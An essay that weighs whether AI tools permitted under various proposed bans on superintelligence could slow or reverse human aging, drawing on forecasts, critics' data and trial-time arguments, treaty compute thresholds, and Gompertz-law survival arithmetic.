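The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects the most diligent and well-informed people to reach escape velocity in the early 2030s. He has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, so he expects it to come first. In an article in Fortune, he argues that simulated trials will use far more patients than real ones can and will show doctors how a treatment affects many different kinds of people. He thinks this will end medicine's slow, linear progress, and that medicine will change much more in the next twenty years than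 it did in the last twenty.

Kurzweil said in the 2000s that medicine would reach escape velocity in about 15 years, or by the mid-2020s at the latest. That hasn't happened. Life expectancy in the United States was about 79 in 2024, almost the same as in 2014. National averages aren't a perfect test, since he mostly meant people who take unusual care of their health, but nobody has shown that any such group is gaining years at the rate escape velocity requires either.

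Demis Hassabis is harder to classify. Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?* reads him as talking about tools like AlphaFold, which could gradually speed up drug discovery. It contrasts him with Amodei, whose hopes, it says, rely on models that train better models. But Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, quotes his remark on the television program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI could bring about the end of disease "within the next decade or so", which would not be gradual. WBUR's *Ask the ethicist* (2025) plays another part of the interview, in which he says that AGI will change pretty much everything and that we may need great new philosophers in the next five or ten years to understand what it means. He expects AGI within about the same period as the end of disease, so we can't tell from his forecast what he thinks tools could do alone. His forecast is also about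 disease rather than aging.

Hassabis has made one smaller forecast that we can check. In January 2025 he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded within Google's parent company, would have drugs designed with AI in clinical trials by the end of the year. It didn't, and the target moved to the end of 2026. A one-year delay is weak evidence of what medicine will look like in 2035, but it suggests that even people with excellent tools underestimate how long the next step will take.

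In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz says that the next 10 to 15 years could be unusually important if AI shortens research, drug discovery and clinical testing. He expects many improvements to build on one another and doesn't think a single breakthrough will end aging. Batin and colleagues hoped for something similar, but Unutmaz's view is hard to treat as a forecast because so much depends on whether AI does speed up this work.

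### How much the tools could do

There is good reason to think AI tools would help aging research, but it is much less clear that they would help enough. In the debate that Slow Boring describes, Piper, who is generally optimistic about AI, said she expected progress against cancer to continue at about the rate of the last 40 years. She argued that language models do best at tasks where someone can check the answer, and that many questions in cancer biology have answers nobody can check. Checking is an even bigger problem for aging, since the final test of a treatment for healthy adults could take decades.

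Emilia Javorsky, a physician who works with Aguirre at the Future of Life Institute, argues in the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer cures more than any shortage of intelligence. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* presents her argument as a reply to people who use the promise of a cure to justify a dangerous AI race. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would harm patients less than its opponents think, because superintelligence would face the same obstacles as tools. But her argument narrows the gap between the two mainly by lowering our expectations of superintelligence, so it offers little comfort to people hoping that tools will save their lives.

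The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of what Javorsky says but thinks she underrates the need for better AI. In *F Cancer*, he quotes the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says current models aren't particularly good at biology or chemistry because they were trained on human language. Marcus wants "deeper forms of artificial intelligence" that can reason better about chemistry, physics and biology. Such systems might still be specialized enough to count as tools. But they don't exist yet, so a ban that froze AI at its present level would prevent anyone from building them.

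## The case that no AI could do it quickly

Other critics of the AI companies doubt that any AI, specialized or general, would stop aging soon. They think biologists are short of measurements rather than ideas. A superintelligence would face the same shortage, so banning it might delay a cure only slightly.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2026) makes this argument in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases and 'solve longevity'*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March. He is responding to people who say that superintelligence would cure cancer and defeat death within a few years. Miller isn't a laboratory biologist and has other reasons to oppose superintelligence, but several people who run laboratories share his main points.

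### Too few measurements

Language models learned from billions of examples of language, and image generators from billions of images. Miller points out that neither learned from academic papers about language or art. A model of the aging body would likewise need detailed measurements of a great many people of different ages, ancestries and medical histories. No such collection exists, and he thinks privacy laws would make it very hard to assemble one.

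In the comments on his post, Miller wrote that we have "probably" 0.01% of the data needed to cure aging. He gave no calculation, and it's hard to see how anyone could make a reliable one without knowing what a successful model would look like.

In *On Using Large Language Models to Understand the Language of Life*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, the geneticists de Magalhães and Church (2026) try to estimate how much data a similar model of human gene activity would need. They start from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained on about 400 billion fragments of text. A person typically knows about 40,000 words, so GPT-3 had roughly 10 million examples per word. They then count transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of their genes, instead of words. Humans have about 253,000 kinds of transcript. If each can be present at five meaningfully different levels, the same ratio calls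 for about 13 trillion measurements. One tissue sample can provide measurements of nearly all the transcripts, so researchers would need about 50 million samples, or 100 million if there are ten levels. The public collections they checked hold between 130,000 and 320,000 human samples.

On these figures, biologists have between 0.1% and 0.6% of what they need, which is at least ten times Miller's guess. De Magalhães and Church call their numbers "educated guesses". The real shortage could be worse, because they count only transcripts and think variety matters more than volume. A model of aging would need samples from every organ, at many ages, in health and disease, and in the order in which changes happen. That order is especially hard to establish because, as Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* explains, measuring what is in a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch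 the same cell grow old.

The shortage could also be smaller than it looks. The calculation assumes that future AI will learn as inefficiently as GPT-3 did. A child learns to talk from about 100 million words, a few thousand times fewer than GPT-3 was trained on. A system that learned about cells as efficiently as a child learns language might already have enough samples, at least in number. But evolution prepared children's brains for language, and nobody knows whether any system could learn biology from so little data.

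De Magalhães and Church are fairly hopeful. They think a model that predicts how human cells change from conception to old age is possible in theory, and that the technology to make the measurements arguably exists. If so, much of the data problem could be solved with money and laboratory work, which could start now. Trey Ideker, a cancer researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told Fortune (2025) that governments should invest as heavily in collecting and linking patient data as they do in computers. He said cancer models have only the data that hospitals are able and willing to share.

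Old records would be of limited help. Transformer quotes the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who says that researchers have "piles and piles of data" but don't know whether anyone can clean it up. A very capable AI might do this well, but it couldn't recover what nobody wrote down, such as what a patient was eating during a study in 1985.

### Slow answers

Developers also improved their language models by having people rate the answers, which takes seconds. Miller's second argument is that bodies don't provide such quick feedback. Someone who takes a longevity drug may not learn for decades whether it worked or caused a slow-developing harm, and the drug's designer, however clever, has to wait just as long.

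Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers can't scale up measurements of how long a primate lives "in any pragmatic way." The quick measure of aging that Amodei and Batin both want would shorten the wait. Transformer notes that AI could help show such a measure is reliable, but only by learning from human trials run at the old, slow pace.

How long a trial must run depends a good deal on the treatment. Suppose a therapy halved 85-year-olds' risk of death, to about that of people eight years younger. Nearly one in ten 85-year-olds dies within a year. If doctors treated 1,000 of them and compared them with 1,000 who were untreated, they might expect about 50 deaths in the treated group in the first year and about 100 in the other, which would be hard to miss. They wouldn't know whether the therapy caused cancer ten years later, but they would know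 that it was worth pursuing. A one-year trial of a drug that slowed aging in 40-year-olds would show almost no difference in deaths, because so few 40-year-olds die. Miller's argument is therefore much stronger against slowing aging than against reversing it.

Even if each trial gave results within a year, ten rounds would take a decade if the design of each therapy depended on knowing why the previous one failed. Superintelligence might need fewer rounds than human scientists, and could run many different trials at once, but it couldn't make any single round much shorter.

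### Ways around the obstacles

One commenter on Miller's post suggested several ways in which a superintelligence could learn faster. Some of them don't obviously require superintelligence.

The first was to run trillions of experiments on "labs on a chip", small devices that test cells or bits of tissue automatically. Miller objected that we lack the data to run them. The commenter reasonably asked why experiments meant to collect data would need data first. Tool AI could plan and analyze these experiments, and laboratories already use robots to test hundreds of tissue samples in parallel. But a piece of tissue on a chip isn't connected to a whole aging body, so no number of these experiments would show everything a treatment does in a person. Robots also can't yet do much of the other work. Kimmel says that no machine comes close to the human hand, and Transformer predicts that building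 robots that can handle wriggling mouse pups will take years, if not decades.

Short-lived animals are another source of quick answers. The commenter imagined a superintelligence making the worm *C. elegans* immortal, and noted that some genetically altered zebrafish develop cancer within two to four weeks. AI tools can also speed up animal tests. *How many countries of geniuses will it take to end death?*, a May 2026 blog post by Michael Chinen, mentions two companies, Olden Labs and Ora Bio, that use AI and robotics to test drugs rapidly on mice and worms. But results in worms may not carry over to people. Biologists have been lengthening the lives of worms since the 1980s, and nobody has yet shown that any of those discoveries makes people live longer.

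Simulation would avoid both problems if it worked, because a computer could run through decades of a patient's life in an afternoon. Miller objected that biology has no basic principles comparable to the physical laws used to forecast weather. The commenter answered that a superintelligence could start with individual atoms and work up. Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that covering the whole Earth with computer chips wouldn't be enough to simulate even a minute of one person's biology. A rough calculation supports her. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and simulations that track atoms usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so simulating one minute would require updating atoms more than 10⁴⁴ times. Any usable simulation would have to leave out almost all of the atomic detail.

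The commenter expected that it could, as weather models do. Some scientists who build models of cells are also less pessimistic than Miller. Covert, Gillies and colleagues (2021), in *A forecast for large-scale, predictive biology*, take meteorology as their example and say that the foundational principles of their own field are becoming established. But aging is much harder to forecast than the weather, because weather forecasters find out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while someone who predicted a drug's effect on a 40-year-old's lifespan might have to wait until 2070.

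Kimmel suggests a different approach in *The new era of predictive biology*, published in The Biologist. Few equations predict how complicated cells behave, so he would have AI learn to predict it from experiments. Specialized tools could do this, and they could make much progress without anyone understanding every molecule. But the approach needs a lot of data, so Miller's first argument still applies.

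The commenter's other ideas seem to need far more than today's tools. One was microscopic robots that would destroy cancer cells and repair the damage of aging. Miller couldn't imagine anyone using them without the first several thousand patients dying "in surprising and gruesome ways." The commenter answered that a superintelligence could practice on the more than 20,000 bodies donated to science each year, and perhaps repair and revive people who had just died. Nobody knows how to build such robots, but because nobody has shown that they are impossible, the commenter thought it risky to bet that a superintelligence couldn't work something out quickly.

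Chinen makes a similar division. He expects AI to improve most kinds of longevity research, but only to make the present slow progress "a bit faster". He sees two routes to something more dramatic. In the first, AI would understand the body so well that it could design a nearly perfect drug with hardly any laboratory work, which he calls close to science fiction. The second is to replace worn-out organs and other body parts, which would require surgeons to know how to connect a new part but not why the old one aged. Better surgical robots would help, and they could be AI tools. Growing the parts is harder, and Chinen is less sure that AI would help much with that.

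Chinen says he would change his mind if Isomorphic Labs could simulate a cell well enough to predict exactly what a new drug does to the cell's molecules inside a living body. He thinks simulations of whole worms would soon follow, and then of more complex animals. He doubts that this will happen within five years but doesn't rule it out.

### What life scientists say about rapid cures

Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that it will be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. The LessWrong post *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease* calls this claim bold but less outlandish each year. Many people who work in biology are unpersuaded by such promises. Jeffrey Reid, who co-founded the Regeneron Genetics Center, argues in Tears in Rain's *We've promised to cure all disease for decades* that respected institutions have been making promises like this for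 55 years. None has come true, though most of the projects produced real but mundane progress. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the latest promise, but not a very strong one, since nobody who made the earlier promises had AI that could do research.

Javorsky goes further and questions whether more intelligence would help much. She told the Center for Humane Technology that there are already more scientists than laboratory places and equipment for them. By some estimates, she added, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and now doubles in 73 days, yet the number of new treatments has stayed flat. The 73-day figure is a poor measure of understanding, because it would mean that doctors know about a thousand times as much about the body as they did two years ago. Her point about laboratories is better. If scientists are already waiting for equipment, adding a million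 artificial ones would mostly make the wait longer, unless they were much better at choosing which experiments to run, as Amodei thinks they would be.

People also disagree about what AI has achieved so far. The biologist Claus Wilke argued in a widely read essay that we still can't predict much of anything in biology. One of his examples is BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to stick to a chosen target. In Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan, who has used such programs in drug development, says BindCraft may have more or less solved the problem of designing such proteins. They could both be right, because a protein can stick to its target perfectly and still do nothing for the patient.

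Few of these critics think AI is useless. Ideker told Fortune that AI and big data could make a "massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone wouldn't solve it. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease. Most of these critics are talking about cancer, and aging is probably harder, since it affects every organ and takes longer to study.

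Amodei's critics also agree with him about what the obstacles are. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his list of them and concludes that his compressed century would require much faster experiments and better data. Unlike most of his critics, Amodei expects powerful AI to supply these.

### What this would mean for a ban

If the critics are right, a ban on superintelligence would shorten the lives of people now alive by very little. But they would have to be right about more than the next few years. Miller's two arguments work well against people who expect a cure almost at once. Another commenter accepted that slow experiments might delay a superintelligence, but still expected it to succeed within "a decade at most". Miller's arguments don't rule out a cure in 20 or 30 years, and most of today's 30-year-olds will still be alive in 30 years.

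The length of the wait under a ban on superintelligence also matters. Suppose superintelligence would take 30 years to bring aging under control, and human scientists with AI tools would take 60. Neither is quick, but a ban would still deprive most of today's 30-year-olds of their chance at treatment. The ban would make little difference to them only if superintelligence took so long that they would miss the treatment anyway, or if scientists with AI tools did not take much longer. Slow experiments do narrow the gap. If both approaches needed the same 25 years of unavoidable waiting, superintelligence could save time only on the rest.

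None of this makes AI tools more likely to succeed. A shortage of data and decades of waiting for results would slow them at least as much as they would slow a superintelligence, and no AI tool has yet produced a treatment that slows aging in people. Miller and others would redirect the AI companies' money to longevity research. That money could pay for more measurements, but by Miller's second argument it couldn't make treatments show results in people any sooner.

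## Which AI systems a ban would leave in use

Whether biologists would have good enough tools under a ban depends on what it forbids, and its advocates disagree about that. Some would forbid only AI systems that outperform every human at nearly every task. Others would forbid training any new model as large as some that companies released for free in 2025.

### Where each proposal draws the line

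The best-known proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is also the vaguest. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." In its press release, the institute requires only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which a system would do sooner. The institute doesn't set a limit on computing power in either document, or say who would decide whether a system met the definition. It doesn't formally exempt medical AI, but a program that only designs drugs would fall far short of either definition.

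Even the signatories read the statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban and says that research on superintelligence should stop. Under Russell's interpretation, companies could presumably keep improving their general models for some time. A ban on superintelligence research might force any company that openly aims at superintelligence to stop much of its work at once.

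A rule about what a system can do is also hard to enforce, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained it. Inspectors can measure computing power in advance, so the other proposals rely on it more.

Besides forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run a system. The cap on running is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly. Developers who combined the three properties would also face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while developers of more limited systems could avoid it. Aguirre sees little need to exempt scientific models from the caps, because he thinks they use far less computation than the systems that worry him. In Keep The Future Human, he judges that people can probably manage AI tools that stay comparable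 to the most advanced systems of early 2025.

Yudkowsky and Soares want something much stricter. As Bostrom summarizes it, their treaty would have no end date and would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, have worked out a detailed version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and would face no restrictions below that. People could keep using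 current AI, but anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

According to Scher and colleagues' figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as their upper limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. They chose a low limit as a precaution because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and they admit that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI. The limit would apply to a model of human cells as well as to a chatbot unless governments made an exception, which they could do because the proposal lets them change the limits during negotiations or afterwards.

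### Whether better algorithms would be legal

Any cap on computation weakens as algorithms improve. If developers learned to get the same results with a quarter of the computation, they could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues expect such progress even before an agreement takes effect. They would therefore restrict research that contributes to frontier AI and research that would make violations harder to detect. They want to keep these restrictions narrow but say they may have to expand them.

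It would be hard to keep a treaty's limits on AI research from affecting biology. A method that let AI learn from far fewer examples could remove much of the shortage of human samples that de Magalhães and Church estimated. But it could also let someone train a dangerous general model on a small number of chips, so a strict treaty would try to prevent its discovery.

Aguirre would leave this research legal. He expects companies that can't build bigger models to spend their money on making smaller ones better and more specialized, which would suit biologists. But governments would then have to keep lowering his caps, or accept that the most capable AI system the law allows would get stronger every year.

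### Where particular systems fall

The table sorts four kinds of system that biologists use or would like to use.

| System | Future of Life Institute | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Legal, and so are better ones | Legal, and so are better ones | Legal; new ones need approval above 10²² |
| Drug-design model | Legal, and so are better ones | Legal, perhaps with limits on public release | Legal; no new ones above 10²⁴ |
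| General language model as a research assistant | Legal until it beats everyone at nearly everything | Legal up to about human level, under human direction | Current ones stay; no new ones above 10²⁴ |
| Agent that plans and runs experiments | Legal on the same terms | Legal only with guaranteed limits on its actions | Legal if it runs on a permitted model |

Protein-structure models are the clearest case of AI systems that a ban would leave in use. If AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, as Aguirre says, it used far less than 10²² operations, and a laboratory could train something similar without asking for permission. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years.

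Some newer biological models are much larger. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using just over 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, a protein-design model announced in 2024. Evo 2, a model of DNA from 2025, has about 40 billion adjustable values and was trained on about nine trillion letters of genetic code. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six per value per letter. Under the strict treaty, biologists could keep both models but couldn't train another of the same size without an exemption.

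The model of human gene activity that de Magalhães and Church have in mind could be larger still. If it had 175 billion adjustable values, as GPT-3 does, and learned once from each of their 13 trillion measurements, training it would take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations by the same rule, or 14 times the limit. A model one-fifteenth the size would be legal, but nobody knows whether it would be good enough.

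A model that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. Aguirre worries that AI could do the work of a team of chemists for someone who wanted a chemical weapon. He would put strong restrictions on what developers can release to the public, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Under those restrictions, a university laboratory might be able to send questions to a company's model but not retrain it on the laboratory's own data.

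It is less clear whether a ban would leave the strongest general models of late 2026 in use. None of them clearly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the Future of Life Institute's statement would allow them, though the looser wording of the press release makes this less certain. They are a good deal more capable than the systems Aguirre thought manageable in early 2025. He would probably still accept one that answered a biologist's questions, but might not accept the same model running a laboratory for a week with nobody checking its work. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using current models that are safe, which might not include all of the strongest ones. They would also prohibit training successors, so a biologist in 2050 might be relying on a model from 2026. That model could read any new paper it was given, but it wouldn't have been trained on the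 24 years of biology since 2026.

An agent that runs experiments would have the most trouble meeting Aguirre's rules. He demands a guarantee that gives the chance of failure as a number, with a good reason to believe that number. Mathematicians can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much more complicated ones. Until then, a laboratory would probably have to restrict its agent by simpler means, such as software that blocks orders for unapproved chemicals.

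His rule that people keep the important decisions would also limit how much work the agents could do. A scientist who spent ten minutes on each proposed experiment could review about 50 in a working day. A million artificial biologists, each proposing one experiment a day, would need about 20,000 such reviewers. Finding that many might be possible, so human approval might slow Amodei's country of virtual biologists without making it useless. Aguirre's cap on running AI and his ban on full AGI would be bigger obstacles to having a million of them. The Future of Life Institute's statement has no such cap. Under the strict treaty, researchers could have them only if the models that already existed were good enough.

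A looser ban would let biologists keep and improve strong general systems, which makes it easier to believe that AI tools would be enough. But it would also give less protection. Scher and colleagues fear that AI able to do AI research could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years, and a ban only on superhuman AI itself might come too late to prevent that. People who say a ban would do little harm to medicine tend to imagine a loose one, while those most worried about extinction tend to want a strict one. Anyone who claims that a ban would provide both safety and medical benefits has to show that the same ban could do both.

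### Superhuman at biology alone

Few advocates of a ban object to programs that outperform every human at one task. Aguirre would allow them, and notes that they already exist in areas like speech, images and scientific prediction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Future of Life Institute's statement, says in the institute's press release that he wants people to build powerful tools for curing diseases "rapidly". He objects to autonomous machines that are smarter than people.

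Biology is much broader than any one of these tasks. A program that predicts protein shapes answers one kind of question, but a system that beat every biologist at biology would also have to read papers, write software, design equipment and decide which surprising results to pursue. Such a system would be fairly general, whatever its makers called it. It could probably do much of an AI researcher's job too, since many biologists already write code and train models.

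The Future of Life Institute's statement would seem to permit such a system, because it might be no better than an ordinary person at law or diplomacy. Aguirre would probably permit it if it only answered questions. He also allows composites of limited programs, which could be highly general and capable as a whole, so human control would be almost the only difference between them and the AGI he wants to forbid. Scher and colleagues would have good reason to oppose training such a system, because they want AI development to stop before AI can automate AI research.

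Specialization wouldn't make the system safe either. Bostrom's worry about bioweapons still applies, since a system that could work out how to stop aging could presumably find many ways to kill people. But he also mentions specialized uses of AGI, without full deployment, as a possible source of anti-aging therapy. Governments might keep a superhuman biology system in a few guarded laboratories and release only the treatments it found. This could be a reasonable compromise for people who accept a loose ban, but not for those who think building such a system is itself the main danger.

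### Stopping early or late

The date of a ban could matter as much as its wording. A strict ban in 2023 would have left biologists with GPT-4, while the same ban today would leave them with far better models. The date matters less under a loose ban, because developers could keep improving legal tools after the ban took effect.

Besides the better tools, Bostrom has a safety reason for preferring a late pause. Once developers have a system capable of AGI, researchers can test it and use it in their work, so he expects safety work to progress fastest at the start of a pause. In one of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls by about 30% in the first three and a half months and by nearly half within 16 months. It then falls by only 5% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. These rates are assumptions. They also matter much less for a permanent ban, since nobody would ever launch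 the system that researchers had made safer, though the better medical tools would still be useful.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper compared the plan to speeding toward a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Scher and colleagues give more specific reasons not to wait. Inspectors can enforce limits now because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers. The longer governments wait, the more likely it is that these chips will spread, that more companies will learn to make them, or that AI will start to improve itself quickly. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a pause that lets research on hardware and algorithms continue. In the worst case, people could eventually build superintelligence on consumer computers, and nobody could enforce limits on it.

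He also worries about pausing too early, because people might decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another one when they needed it. Another commenter thought this might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was unlikely to be true of one in 2026.

Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. A government that delayed a strict ban to get better medical tools might therefore gain only a few more years of progress. Even that could help patients a lot, because biologists would use those tools for as long as the ban lasted.

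## How much aging would have to slow, and for whom

Any tools a ban left in use would save today's adults only if they led to treatments strong enough to help people their age. The strength needed depends on how steeply the risk of death rises with age and how high it already is when treatment begins.

### The Gompertz law

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that death rates rise exponentially over much of adult life. His law gives the death rate at age x as

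m(x) = A·exp(bx)

where A sets the general level of risk and b sets how steeply it climbs. The rate doubles every 0.693/b years, 0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2. If b is 0.09, it doubles every 7.7 years.

We can use the law to work out how long someone is likely to live. A person whose death rate is m today will have a rate of m·exp(bt) after t years. Adding up the rates over those years gives (m/b)·(exp(bt) − 1), and the chance of surviving them is exp of minus that total. Half of such people will have died when the total reaches 0.693, so their median remaining life is

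t = ln(1 + 0.693·b/m)/b

If a 40-year-old's death rate, m, is 0.0015 (1.5 deaths per thousand people per year) and b is 0.09, then 0.693·b/m is about 41.6 and t is about 42 years, so the median age at death is about 82.

A treatment that slowed aging would reduce b from age 40 on without changing the 40-year-old's current death rate. Halving b would raise the median age at death to about 108, and cutting it by 90% would raise it to about 222. For a 40-year-old to gain ten years, b would have to fall by about a quarter. Gaining 20 years would require a reduction of about 40%, and gaining 50 years would require about two-thirds.

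The same treatments would do much less for a 70-year-old, whose death rate is already about 0.022 per year. Median remaining life would rise from about 15 years to 19 if b were half as large, and to 27 if b were a tenth as large. The table gives the median age at death for people who start treatment at three different ages.

| Effect on b | Treated from 40 | Treated from 70 | Treated from 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
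| No change | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Halved | 108 | 89 | 90 |
| Cut by 90% | 222 | 97 | 92 |
| Cut to zero | 502 | 101 | 93 |

The last row describes people who stop aging. A 70-year-old who stopped aging would gain only about 16 years, because he would still face a 70-year-old's risk of death every year. An 80-year-old would gain about four years. No treatment that only slowed aging could therefore give either of them a large gain.

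Reversing aging would help old people far more than slowing it. If doctors could return a 70-year-old to the death rate of a 40-year-old, he could expect another 42 years even if he then aged at the ordinary speed. An 80-year-old returned to the death rate of a 60-year-old could expect about 23 more years instead of eight. So slowing aging could save many young people, but people who are already old need at least some reversal.

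Delay also reduces how much people gain from a treatment, even if they live to receive it. If our 40-year-old survived a 20-year wait for the treatment that halves b, he would gain about 10 years from it instead of 27. A ban that delayed such a treatment would therefore harm people like him as well as those who died waiting.

### How well the law fits

These numbers are close to real ones. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the law to the death rates of American men from 2010 to 2019 and finds that it works well from age 40, with b at about 0.085. The fitted death rates are about 0.0017 at 40 and 0.022 at 70. With these values, the formula gives a 40-year-old man a median age at death of 82, which rises to 108 if b is halved and to 214 if b falls by 90%.

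Life tables give the average remaining life rather than the median, but at 70 the two are nearly the same. The average in the illustration is 15.0 years. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, which reproduces the Social Security figures for 2021, gives 13.7 years for men and 16.0 for women. COVID raised death rates that year, so a normal year's figures would be slightly higher.

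The law is less reliable at very old ages. Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, says biologists no longer regard it as a fundamental law of mortality, partly because other patterns appear in advanced old age. Many studies have found that death rates climb more slowly after about 80 than the law implies, although *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* disputes some of that evidence. Nobody has ever lived to 123, let alone 222, so the larger figures in the table are hypothetical calculations that show how much depends on b, not forecasts.

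### Why curing one disease adds so little

By the same arithmetic, a cure for cancer would extend lives only modestly. If a cure prevented a fraction f of deaths at every age, it would lower the whole mortality curve without making it less steep. People would gain about −ln(1 − f)/b years, the time aging takes to raise their risk back to its previous level.

Heart disease and cancer were the two leading causes of death in the United States in 2023 (Murphy, Kochanek and colleagues, 2024, *Mortality in the United States, 2023*). Each accounts for roughly a fifth of deaths. With b at 0.09, curing either one would add about two and a half years. Curing both would add about six, slightly more than the sum of the two gains, because someone saved from cancer gains more years if heart disease can't kill them either.

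Published estimates are similar. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies public health at the University of Illinois Chicago, and two colleagues estimated in 1990 that eliminating cancer would add about three years to American life expectancy at birth. Eliminating ischemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, would add slightly more than three. These estimates are a little higher than those from the rough calculation, partly because cancer kills many people before old age.

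In *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?*, Olshansky argues that medicine now adds less and less time to people's lives, much of it with frailty and disability. He thinks researchers should target aging itself. If AI tools cured cancer and heart disease within ten years but did nothing else, a typical 40-year-old would still die at about 88.

### Escape velocity

De Grey argues in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that a series of treatments could keep people alive indefinitely if medicine lowered the death rate at every age by more than about 10% each year. The death rate rises by about that much with each year of age at the ages when most people die, so a person's risk would then fall as they got older, and their remaining life expectancy would grow.

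Even then, many old people would die before their risk had fallen far enough. If death rates at every age fell by 10% a year forever, with b at 0.09 as before, about 91% of 40-year-olds would survive indefinitely, compared with 23% of 70-year-olds and 3% of 80-year-olds. This difference between ages is why de Grey could write that the first person to live to 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150.

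Medicine is far from this speed. When death rates fall by 2% a year, life expectancy rises by roughly 0.2 years per year, which is about the best most rich countries now achieve. Escape velocity requires a sustained rise about five times as fast.

De Grey expects it to continue because he thinks a first generation of treatments might lengthen healthy life by 30%. That would give recipients another 20 years, which he calls "an eternity in science", and a second generation could then add another 30%. He doesn't think drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet would do this. Such diets lengthen the lives of mice by a large percentage, but he argues that a longer-lived species would gain little more time than mice do. He relies instead on repairing seven kinds of accumulated damage, and says doctors could keep improving the repairs without a new conceptual breakthrough.

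Survival depends heavily on how often new treatments arrive. If a treatment gave people the death rate of someone 20 years younger, and another equally good one followed every 20 years, a person first treated at 60 would return to a biological age of 40, reach 60 again by the next treatment, and repeat the cycle. About 8% of such people would die in each interval, and about two-thirds would be alive after a century. If the treatments came every 30 years instead, the same person would reach a biological age of 70 before the second treatment, 80 before the third and 90 before the fourth. Only about one in nine would survive those 90 years.

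There are good reasons to doubt that the advances would keep coming at the required pace. Researchers would presumably repair the most accessible damage first, and the rest might be much harder to repair. New kinds of damage could also appear at ages nobody has reached. De Grey expects researchers to anticipate these problems with more and more time to spare, but they would have no 140-year-olds to study until the first patients reached that age. Progress in other fields sometimes stops. Airliners, for example, got much faster until about 1960 and have hardly got any faster since.

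None of this rules out escape velocity. Treatments might arrive faster than people needed them, and a very good early treatment would leave plenty of time to develop the next. But under a permanent ban, human scientists and their AI tools would have to produce every treatment in the series.

### The recent slowdown

Life expectancy in rich countries rose by about 30 years during the 20th century, and some demographers expected it to keep rising at a similar rate. Olshansky and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Australia, France, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade.

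This is much less than the large or open-ended gains people hope to get from superintelligence. At 0.3 years per year, life expectancy would take more than 65 years to rise by 20 years. Yet most of the populations have fallen well short of even this pace. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024) reports that life expectancy in the eight countries and Hong Kong rose by an average of 6.5 years over the whole period, and that the annual gain has dropped below 0.2 years in nearly all of them. The exceptions were South Korea and Hong Kong, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, probably because their main gains came later. American life expectancy fell during part of the period.

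The paper also estimates that about 5% of newborn girls and 2% of newborn boys across these populations will reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, the figures are only 12.8% and 4.4%. Olshansky and colleagues calculated that under steady radical life extension, about one Japanese woman in five would live past 120, and 6% would live to 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that he hoped readers would find this ridiculous.

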